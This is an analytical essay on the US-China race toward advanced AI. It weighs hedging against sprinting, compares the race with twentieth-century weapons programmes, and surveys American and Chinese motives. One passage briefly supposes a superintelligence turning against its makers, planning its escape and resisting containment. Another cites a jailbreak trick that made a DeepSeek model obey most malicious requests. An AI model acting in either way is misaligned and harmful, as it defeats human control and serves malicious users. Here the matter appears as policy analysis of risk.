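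Models are easier to copy than power stations. A state with plenty of chips and slightly worse models might have a high chance, h, of catching up, while a state with neither would have almost no chance if progress after the proof was fast. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies go first and then exploiting what they learn. That makes sense for a government that thinks it has a good chance of catching up, but much less sense for one that expects an intelligence explosion.

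The proof might also come too late if a laboratory kept its breakthrough secret until it had a large lead. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether a new AGI gave a lasting first-mover advantage. A state that can spot the signs early gains more from waiting and risks less.

A state can also learn about the danger by waiting. In the earlier case, with G at 50 and C at 600, suppose r is equally likely to be zero or 20%. The average is 10%, so racing immediately is a bad idea. But if the state could first learn the value of r from safety research, it could race only if r is zero, and would gain 50 half the time. Being able to do this is worth 25 before costs, if the capability is possible and nobody else reaches it in the meantime.

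### Hedging and sprinting

A government can also hedge by spending a moderate amount now to make catching up easier later. It might pay for data centres that are useful anyway, spare electricity, a few good research groups, and military communications that would withstand a much more skilled hacker. A sprint is an attempt to develop the capability first, at almost any cost and before anybody knows whether it is possible.

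In the earlier example, starting now was worth 10. Suppose an unprepared state has a 30% chance of catching up, so that waiting is worth only 3. If it spends 3 on a hedge that raises the chance to 90%, waiting is worth 15, or 12 after paying for the hedge, which makes the hedge the best choice. If progress after the proof is so fast that even a prepared state has only a 60% chance, the hedge is worth 6 after its cost, and the state should start now.

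The choice therefore depends on how far preparation can raise h, and people disagree about that largely because they disagree about how AI will develop. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, note that people who want Washington to prioritise the frontier assume that breakthroughs will compound and be hard to replicate. People who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman think it dangerous to rely entirely on either assumption. They want policymakers to plan for the most likely future and then test their plans against more dangerous ones, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP.

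Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose something close to a hedge for the United States. They would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Their plan is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave future leaders as many options as possible, without trying to win the race or restricting the pace of progress. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that countries are also in a long-term competition to accumulate the benefits of AI, net of the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles accidents well could do better in the long run than one that reaches each new model first.

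*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* goes further, arguing that uncertainty favours cooperation. Even experts disagree about what current AI can do, and some of the research is secret, so a state that seeks dominance can't be confident of getting it. This is a good argument against staking everything on winning the race, but it doesn't show that a rival will cooperate, so a cautious government would probably still want a hedge.

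Hedging is harder for the leader. A follower can wait for somebody else to prove that the capability is possible, but a leader that waits for the same proof may have to give up its lead first. It could slow down a little and keep a smaller lead if it knew how far behind its rivals were. Its rivals would see new data centres and power lines, which look much the same whether a government is hedging or preparing to sprint.

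## Earlier races for weapons that did not yet exist

Several governments in the twentieth century spent heavily on weapons that nobody had yet built, largely because they feared that an enemy would build them first. Declassified documents and memoirs now make it possible to compare some of those fears with what the enemy was doing at the time. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024, a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to acquire AGI.

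### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled from Hitler soon worried that he would use the discovery to build an atomic bomb. The *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939), dated 2 August, raised this concern. Einstein prepared it with the physicist Leo Szilard and the economist Alexander Sachs, and Sachs delivered it in person.

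Einstein had little evidence. He thought a chain reaction in uranium might become possible but called a powerful new bomb "conceivable -- though much less certain" (reprinted by the Carnegie Endowment, 2005). His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior official, was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

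Letters of Note's *Einstein's one great mistake* (2009) recounts that Roosevelt responded by creating an advisory committee. The committee's first grant was only $6,000. Substantial funding came after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. In the autumn of 1942 the US Army was acquiring land in Tennessee for uranium plants, before the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December. By the end of the war the project had cost about $2bn.

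Germany never came close to building a bomb. Its army had concluded in early 1942 that one would arrive too late to affect the war, and the research continued on a small scale. The Americans learned this through Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the advancing troops in search of German nuclear work. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found von Weizsäcker's papers, which convinced its chief scientist that Germany had no bomb. The following April, it reached an experimental reactor at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction.

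The Manhattan Project continued after Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb, and its first test came two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944, after hearing that the Germans had abandoned their effort, but hardly anyone followed him. In a 1985 essay he recalled his colleagues' reasons for staying. Most often they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

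Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had been an ally against Germany and the United States had not built its bomb to use against the Soviets.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. American scientists had thought this was still years away, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, so Washington had good reason to distrust reassuring estimates. Americans then feared that the Soviets would be first to build a hydrogen bomb, known at the time as the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and could be made larger by adding more deuterium.

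The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, gave a concerted programme a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It warned that only building and exploding a bomb could show whether a design worked. None of the eight members present supported the effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, arguing that its danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They did not think American work would deter the Russians from building one, and they argued that existing atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Russians did. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted a joint pledge with other countries not to build the weapon, and expected to detect a test by any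 country that broke it.

In terms of the earlier algebra, the advisers put q above 50%. They still opposed racing because they thought C was enormous and G was small, since the United States could already devastate the Soviet Union.

The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb. Their chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent President Truman their memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. It reported that the Russians could probably develop the weapon about as quickly as the Americans, and that the new bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. Gordon Dean, in the minority, objected that renouncing the weapon could give Moscow a monopoly. He wanted to approach the Kremlin secretly about arms control and go ahead with the bomb only if that failed.

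On 31 January 1950, in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and he made this sound routine. Officially the aim was only to find out whether the bomb was feasible, but Truman also ordered work on the means of delivering it, as Foster later reminded his colleagues in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. The officials who had advised Truman saw the difficulty, and the National Security Council's *NSC 68* raises the question of whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge the more fundamental decisions that would follow a successful test.

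In 1950 nobody had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that year that the existing design would need far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than its supporters had assumed. He and Enrico Fermi then calculated that pure deuterium probably would not burn. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in his *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) that every important point of the programme had proved wrong.

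The laboratory kept working, and in early 1951 Ulam and Edward Teller devised a different design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel. The United States tested it successfully on 1 November 1952. Truman's order had worked, although Bethe considered the invention largely accidental and doubted that harder work would have brought it sooner. In an essay written in 1954, *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1982), he called it folly to count on such miracles. A government that insisted on a sound design before starting would have avoided a bad gamble in 1950, but it might also have failed to get the weapon.

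### Were the racers right about Moscow?

The best argument for Truman's decision is that the Soviet Union had already started. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* reports that the Soviet government ordered its weapons laboratory to investigate a hydrogen bomb on 10 June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's announcement. That autumn Andrei Sakharov conceived the Layer Cake, a design with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons, and in November 1955 tested a more powerful bomb that used the same principle as the American one.

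American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet work. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it. AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes his recollection of his group's "inner certainty that this work was indispensable". Most of the American advisers had hoped to limit war by setting an example, but there is little evidence that Stalin would have followed it.

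The Soviet programme was partly a response to reports of an American one. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a description of the American design. Goncharov writes that Soviet leaders read it as evidence of potential major American advances and demanded drastic measures. But Los Alamos had already cut back its work on large hydrogen weapons after the summer of 1947 because it had no promising design.

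In November 1945 a Soviet agent asked the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about a superbomb, and Bohr replied that he thought a bomb made of some new substance was unreal. The directors of the Soviet project still did not believe they could ignore reports of a superbomb, though they concentrated on the atomic bomb for the time being.

Truman's announcement then sped up the Soviet hydrogen bomb program. According to Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, within four days a Soviet committee had discussed how to advance the bomb, and by 26 February 1950 the government had ordered a full-scale weapon with a target date of 1954. Soviet scientists also learned from American success. After a huge American explosion in March 1954, they knew that an efficient design existed and that it could not be either of the two they had been working on. They found the principle themselves within about two months.

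A better American policy might therefore have been to continue research but delay tests. Bethe suggested something like this, with more theoretical work at Los Alamos but no immediate steps towards major hardware. He also thought a ban on development could have held without inspections, because no country would trust such a complicated weapon without testing it, and others would detect the test. A state could still have prepared secretly for years before breaking the agreement. But Bethe thought the American position would have been tenable even if only the Russians had obtained the bomb. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* likewise concludes that the advisers Truman overruled were basically correct.

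### The missile gap

By 1957 the fear had shifted from the bombs to the missiles that could carry them. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that August and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. It had not yet built a large ICBM force, but Americans feared a missile gap, meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy American bombers on the ground.

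In December 1957 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet missile programme was an extremely high priority and might even be a crash programme. A later CIA essay (1975) attributed the long dispute that followed to a major gap in information. Analysts knew what the missiles could do in tests, but they could not see most of the country, so they had to guess how many missiles a determined enemy would build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged high guesses by boasting about his rockets.

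In early 1960, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Air Force intelligence expected a total near the top of that range, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*. The actual force was tiny, and the Soviet Union deployed only four R-7s, its first ICBMs, at the northern base of Plesetsk, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare. The R-7 was too impractical to deploy in large numbers, and the Soviet military was waiting for a better missile.

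The first successful spy satellite flew in August 1960, but satellite photographs did not settle the matter until late 1961, as Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to no more than 25 Soviet missiles, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. Air Force intelligence dissented in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). It still thought about 50 launchers likely, partly because it saw the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of substantial missile strength.

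The American build-up continued after the gap disappeared. In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. The next month President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. The United States eventually had 1,000 Minutemen. In a 1967 speech, McNamara explained that planners had insured against what Moscow might build, and conceded that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

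A 1968 CIA paper in *History of the 'Missile Gap'* concludes that intelligence estimates contributed to the missile-gap crisis but did not create it. Kennedy's party also wanted a political issue, and the armed services wanted missiles. The Soviet Union, which was in fact behind, then began its own large build-up and overtook the United States in the number of ICBMs around 1970.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

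In this case the Soviet Union feared an imaginary American programme. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned their development, production and stockpiling but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme.

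Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating on the treaty banning biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who later defected, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this for most of his career. The officials had some reason for suspicion. The CIA had kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order, as Congress revealed in 1975. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has also argued that double agents working for the United States fed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme, which would mean that the United States helped to create the threat it had tried to end by treaty.

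Fear of American cheating was one motive for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Another was a warning from Soviet biologists, led by Yuri Ovchinnikov, that the country was falling behind in genetic engineering, which they argued could produce new kinds of weapon. The government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them tried to engineer new pathogens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on contaminated meat.

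The Americans had in fact closed their offensive programme. Alibek visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and found old facilities that had clearly been out of use for years. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying that the United States was violating the treaty. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, ordered an end to the offensive work in 1992, after the Soviet state had collapsed. His new government had little money and wanted Western help. Some Russian military laboratories remained closed to foreigners, and the US government still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

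Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, but the Soviet Union expanded its own. The United States still lost little by stopping, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The case supports the claim of the hydrogen bomb's opponents that a state can sometimes safely let a rival be the only one with a terrible weapon, but not their hope that the rival would follow a good example.

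### What recurs

Governments repeatedly overestimated their rivals' weapons programs. The United States did so with Germany's atomic bomb and Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union did so with the American hydrogen bomb in 1948 and American biological weapons after 1972. Secrecy led to underestimates as well. The Soviet atomic bomb surprised Washington, and the West largely missed the scale of Biopreparat until a defector described it in 1989, so alarming estimates cannot all be discounted. Officials who remembered such surprises tended to plan for the worst, a sensible policy for one country that became expensive when both sides followed it.

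The programmes continued even after news arrived that a rival was less of a threat than feared. By then they employed thousands of people, and somebody could usually supply a new reason to continue. For the Manhattan Project the new reason was the war with Japan, and for Minuteman it was the missiles that Moscow might build later. These four famous cases cannot show how often such programmes continue after their original purpose is gone, because historians pay less attention to the ones that governments quietly cancelled.

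Rivals could see or steal evidence of a weapons programme much more easily than they could check the motive behind it. The United States intended its atomic bomb for Germany, but the bomb frightened Stalin. It later built missiles to counter a Soviet force that did not exist, which encouraged the Soviet Union to build one. Political scientists call this pattern the spiral model.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

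Governments ran the atomic programmes, and Truman could order the hydrogen bomb or refuse it because no American company was going to build one on its own. Frontier AI comes from private companies. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect a superintelligence project to need so many resources that only states in control of laboratories, data centres and chip factories could carry it out. But an American president who decided against such a project today would have to restrain several companies as well as decline to fund a laboratory.

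Civilian use makes restraint harder too. The commissioners told Truman that the hydrogen bomb had no apparent peacetime application, so renouncing it would not have hurt the economy. A government that gave up frontier AI might also give up medical research and economic growth. Katzke and Futerman think states could avoid most of these losses, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Their claim is doubtful while companies develop their most powerful models for ordinary customers and run them in the same data centres. It would be more plausible if a government moved the most dangerous work into a separate secret programme, as the United States did with the bomb.

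Unlike a hydrogen bomb, a superintelligence might also act against the state that built it. The commissioners worried that about ten explosions might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but a bomb in storage would not try to explode. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing implies a greater danger to an AI's makers, because an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten them if they lost control of it. They add that the very rapid improvement needed for such an advantage would leave less time to make the AI safe. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk is a closer parallel than the bomb, since it killed people in the country that had made it, but anthrax could not plan its escape or resist containment.

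## Why the United States seeks to keep its lead

The United States already has most of the world's AI chips and the best models, so it is racing mainly to avoid being overtaken. Some Americans worry about what a dictatorship would do with the feared capability, while others care mainly about military power or selling American technology abroad. Many people who fear losing control of AI also want a lead, because they hope it would leave time to make the technology safe. Politicians often give all these reasons in the same speech, but the reasons can lead to opposite policies.

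### Fear of an authoritarian first mover

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him from a team working on the safety of superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. A ruler with robot police and AI that checked every citizen for signs of dissent would no longer depend on human soldiers and police.

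Aschenbrenner wants to preserve political systems in which people can find and correct their mistakes. He does not base his case on American values being better, because he says he does not know which values are right. He admits that anyone with such power would find it hard not to use it, and hopes that the American constitution would restrain an American leader.

However, an American lead would not by itself prevent repression in China. If the Chinese government got the same AI a year later, it could repress its citizens just as effectively. The fear of permanent dictatorship is a reason to race only if the United States would use its lead to stop China from getting the technology, or if China would use a lead to dominate other countries.

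Aschenbrenner expects that a country leading in AI could dominate others, and his main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence squeezed a century of military progress into a decade, a country two or three years ahead would have a lead of the same size.

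But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome a nuclear arsenal too, perhaps with millions of mouse-sized drones to find and sabotage the weapons. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes apply here. The coalition also had its better weapons in large numbers, with trained crews, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on robots multiplying factories fast enough to match that.

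He was partly right about China's prospects. In 2024 he warned against counting China out, and its laboratories have since stayed within months of the frontier. But he expected China to keep up by building more power stations than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He did not think chips would be the main constraint on the largest projects, though they now look like China's biggest problem.

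Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. After leaving OpenAI, he founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5bn, according to course notes from Aalborg University. The fund would probably do better if governments and companies believed him.

### Military superiority

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most ambitious official proposal. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

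The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority in the American system for allocating defence production. A supplier has to fill a DX order before any other, so a factory making electrical transformers might have to serve an AI data centre before a city's power company.

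The USCC reasoned that a country that leads in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power in its favour. Its key findings on AI describe Chinese work on unmanned vehicles, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare" (influencing how an enemy thinks). They do not describe a Chinese project to build AGI, and they put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and AI models. The Commission therefore wanted to guard against what China might do later, much as McNamara's planners had guarded against missiles that Moscow might build.

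Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. His historical claim may still be correct, but Ding's examples suggest that the countries that gained most from new technologies were often not the ones that invented them.

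### Markets and standards

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 puts more weight on commercial power. In it, the government predicts that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits, according to *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a preamble quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

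A foreign health ministry that builds its systems on American chips and models will probably buy American products again, because its staff have learned to use them and its programmers have written software for them. The revenue helps pay for the next generation of models, and the ministry has less reason to adopt technical standards written in Beijing. The United States government therefore plans to export American AI to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, as it explains in *America's AI Action Plan*.

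Even someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible might accept this argument, because they could still want American companies to sell more software. But that goal does not require having the very best model, as the popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows. Caleb Withers of CNAS judged in 2025 that these models were beating American open-weight models in both capability and use.

Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, sees a tension between calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. Some foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and they have seen Washington use trade to coerce other countries. Talk of dominance may encourage them to look for another supplier.

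The commercial argument also conflicts with the military one. A government that wants American standards everywhere should sell its technology widely, but if it fears the Chinese army, it should also be careful about who can use that technology. The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to keep the American lead, but Janet Egan, another CNAS researcher, notes that Biden's relied heavily on chip export rules, while Trump withdrew its proposed worldwide limits and promoted sales abroad.

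Technology companies praised the plan, and the White House collected their statements in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The chip designer Arm expected the plan to speed up the building of data centres, and Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, welcomed the removal of "roadblocks". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whose Chinese rivals give away models that compete with its own, went further in August 2026 and wrote of the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report.

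### Time for safety

A lead could also let the United States slow down at a dangerous moment. Aschenbrenner imagines that researchers might need to delay an intelligence explosion by six months to check that they could control the new systems. If China kept going at the same speed, a two-year American lead would shrink to 18 months. With only a two-month lead, the United States would fall four months behind, so its leaders would probably not risk the delay.

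He dismisses an early treaty as fanciful because governments that feared superintelligence would also see what they could gain by breaking the agreement. A few months of secret work, he thinks, might be enough. He expects the United States to lead first and then persuade or force other countries to accept safety rules, much as it once offered help with civilian nuclear power in return for promises not to build bombs.

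The present lead is rather short for this purpose. In late 2025, Chris McGuire, who helped design the chip export rules under Biden, put it at "months but not years" in *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, which the Hindustan Times republished from the Wall Street Journal. If China's best models are now four to eight months behind, a six-month delay could use up most or all of the lead.

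Several competing American companies share the lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to each other than either is to its Chinese competitors, so a company that stopped for six months would fall behind an American rival before a Chinese one. The country could use its lead for safety only if the companies slowed down together or the government made them. In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, but officials have often wanted the opposite. Vice President JD Vance told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

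### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic combines most of these arguments in *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. The company expects AI to be transforming economies and military power by 2028, and the paper compares a future in which the United States is far ahead with one in which China is almost level.

Anthropic puts the current American lead at "at least several months" and thinks it "may be possible" to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, the United States and its allies would mainly have to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models and from getting American computing power through smuggled chips and foreign data centres. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and faster adoption of AI in democracies.

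If all this worked, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also expects an advantage in chips to speed up American research, and cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Anthropic gives no calculation that derives a lead of 12 to 24 months from this advantage in chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of how far behind China would be without copying gives some support to the 12-month figure. The 24-month figure has less support and would require the controls to work well and the American advantage to keep growing.

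Anthropic's most concrete evidence for the value of being first comes from its Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. This is a real advantage to being first, although a lead of a few months seems to have been enough to gain it.

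The company also argues that a clear lead would make everyone safer, because in a close race firms would be pressured to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation by 2025, and an American government test found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show that it matters who builds the most capable AI, but not that a company with a longer lead would use the extra time to make its models safer.

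In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, China becomes more willing to cooperate as it falls behind, and American superiority deters aggression. Anthropic says little else about how Beijing might react. A Chinese government that expected to be permanently weaker might instead try to steal the leading model, or act against Taiwan while it still could. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the newsletter ChinAI compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and complains that the company ignores contrary evidence. That criticism is a little unfair about chips, since Anthropic cites Chinese executives who say that shortages hold them back, but it fits Anthropic's account of Beijing's reaction much better.

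Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models, and distillation copies products like its own. The measures the company recommends would weaken its competitors, whether or not those measures improved national security.

Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over the best models, their use at home, sales abroad and political stability. Yet it also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and says an advantage in compute grows into a durable lead in AI. If China could never catch up after a certain point, that point would effectively be a finish line.

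### What Washington has done

A year after the Commission's report, Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project, calling for an effort of comparable urgency and ambition. His executive order of 24 November, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), declared that America was in a race for global technology dominance. The Department of Energy would combine government supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, on which AI agents could test hypotheses and run experiments. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

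Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology. He gave it 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The order does not mention AGI. Its plan to use AI in science might help the United States keep its lead, but it is quite different from the crash programme the Commission wanted.

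The order also provides no new money. Trump made the main tasks subject to the funds Congress approves, and the only cost he assigned was for publishing the order, which the Department of Energy must pay. The federal government spends far less on non-defence AI research than the companies invest, whereas it paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project.

Washington has also avoided binding rules. According to the Associated Press, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

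Two weeks earlier, Trump had declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues, adding that the United States was leading China and everybody else. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). Trump conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but said he would not let anyone control or stifle it.

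He also said that Americans had invented superintelligence and that it was already bringing prosperity, so he was evidently talking about today's AI. Foreign governments cannot tell from such speeches whether the United States is trying to build the feared capability or mainly wants its companies to sell more of their existing AI.

### Americans who would not race to win

Some American strategists accept that advanced AI is dangerous but do not think Washington should try to win a race to it. Frelinger and Mueller regard the race itself as a serious threat to national security. They blame the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because it encourages everyone to take greater risks. Their Rideout strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt.

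Some proposals draw on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, made a surprise attack less attractive because they would survive it and could strike back. Similarly, an enemy would have less reason to attack American data centres if the industry could recover quickly. Better defences against AI-enabled forces would also make a rival's breakthrough less frightening, so American leaders would not have to speed up AI development every time one was reported.

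The strategy works only if defences can keep up. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, the United States could tolerate coming second for a while, and avoiding a war or an accident would matter more than speed. But a resilient power grid would be of little use if Aschenbrenner is right that the leading country would be decades ahead militarily.

Another proposal linked to RAND, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, relies on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats to attack a rival's AI projects. It depends more on China's cooperation than Rideout does, because the United States can protect its own data centres alone, while mutual restraint requires China to take part.

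In the Hindustan Times article, Paul Triolo, a former US government analyst who now advises companies on technology policy, calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. Neither side trusts the other to observe limits, so both act in ways that confirm the other's fears. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that the language of national survival makes extraordinary measures seem reasonable, and so makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. In RAND's policy exercise, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage did favour responses that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

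However, calmer American language would not necessarily stop China, whose government already has its own reasons to compete. The Soviet Union had begun work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman announced the American programme, but it worked faster afterwards. American talk of winning could speed up China's work in the same way.

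## Why China seeks to catch up

China's government made AI a national priority years before American politicians began talking about a race to superintelligence. It hopes AI will modernise the army and keep the economy growing as the population ages. It also fears that if China falls behind, the United States will be able to halt its rise, and American limits on chip sales have strengthened that fear. Specialists disagree about whether China is racing for AGI, because most Chinese policy aims to get factories, hospitals and offices to use the AI that already exists.

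### The reasons given in 2017

In its national plan of July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. One stated purpose was "to build China's first-mover advantage", according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Part of the State Council's reasoning was that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a way to become more competitive and protect their security, and it concluded that China had to seize the initiative.

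The economic case was that growth had slowed and AI could be a new source of it. The State Council also listed an ageing population among the country's serious challenges and wanted AI used in medical care and pensions. As people retire, fewer workers have to support more pensioners, so each worker needs to produce more. Robots that weld car doors and software that reads hospital scans would both help, but neither has to be better than its American equivalent. A hospital in Chengdu gains almost as much from a model six months behind the frontier as from the best one, so the economic case gives China a reason to stay close to the leaders, but a much weaker reason to overtake them.

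The State Council also wanted AI to help maintain social stability, partly by detecting changes in the public's mood early enough for officials to react. The dictatorship with perfect surveillance that Aschenbrenner fears would be an extreme version of this. Maintaining stability is a strong motive for a government that wants to stay in power, but again, policing China does not require better models than America's.

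The military motive depends more on what rivals have. The 2017 plan called for civilian and military researchers to share their results and facilities, and for AI to strengthen national defence. According to the defence publisher Janes, the five-year plan adopted in March 2026 prioritises what the Chinese armed forces call "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned and autonomous systems and networked information. A drone swarm is useful against Taiwan or the American navy only if it can beat their defences, so a lag in military AI could matter a great deal. However, the model that steers a drone has to be small and reliable, and may have little in common with the much larger models at the frontier.

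China sought self-reliance before Washington restricted sales of the best AI chips. In 2017 the State Council admitted that China lacked major original work in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. The council wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that China's "core smart economy industries" were already worth at least that much. If the two phrases cover the same companies, China met the target about four years early, although it has not yet met its goal of leading the world in AI.

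### Pressure on the companies in 2024

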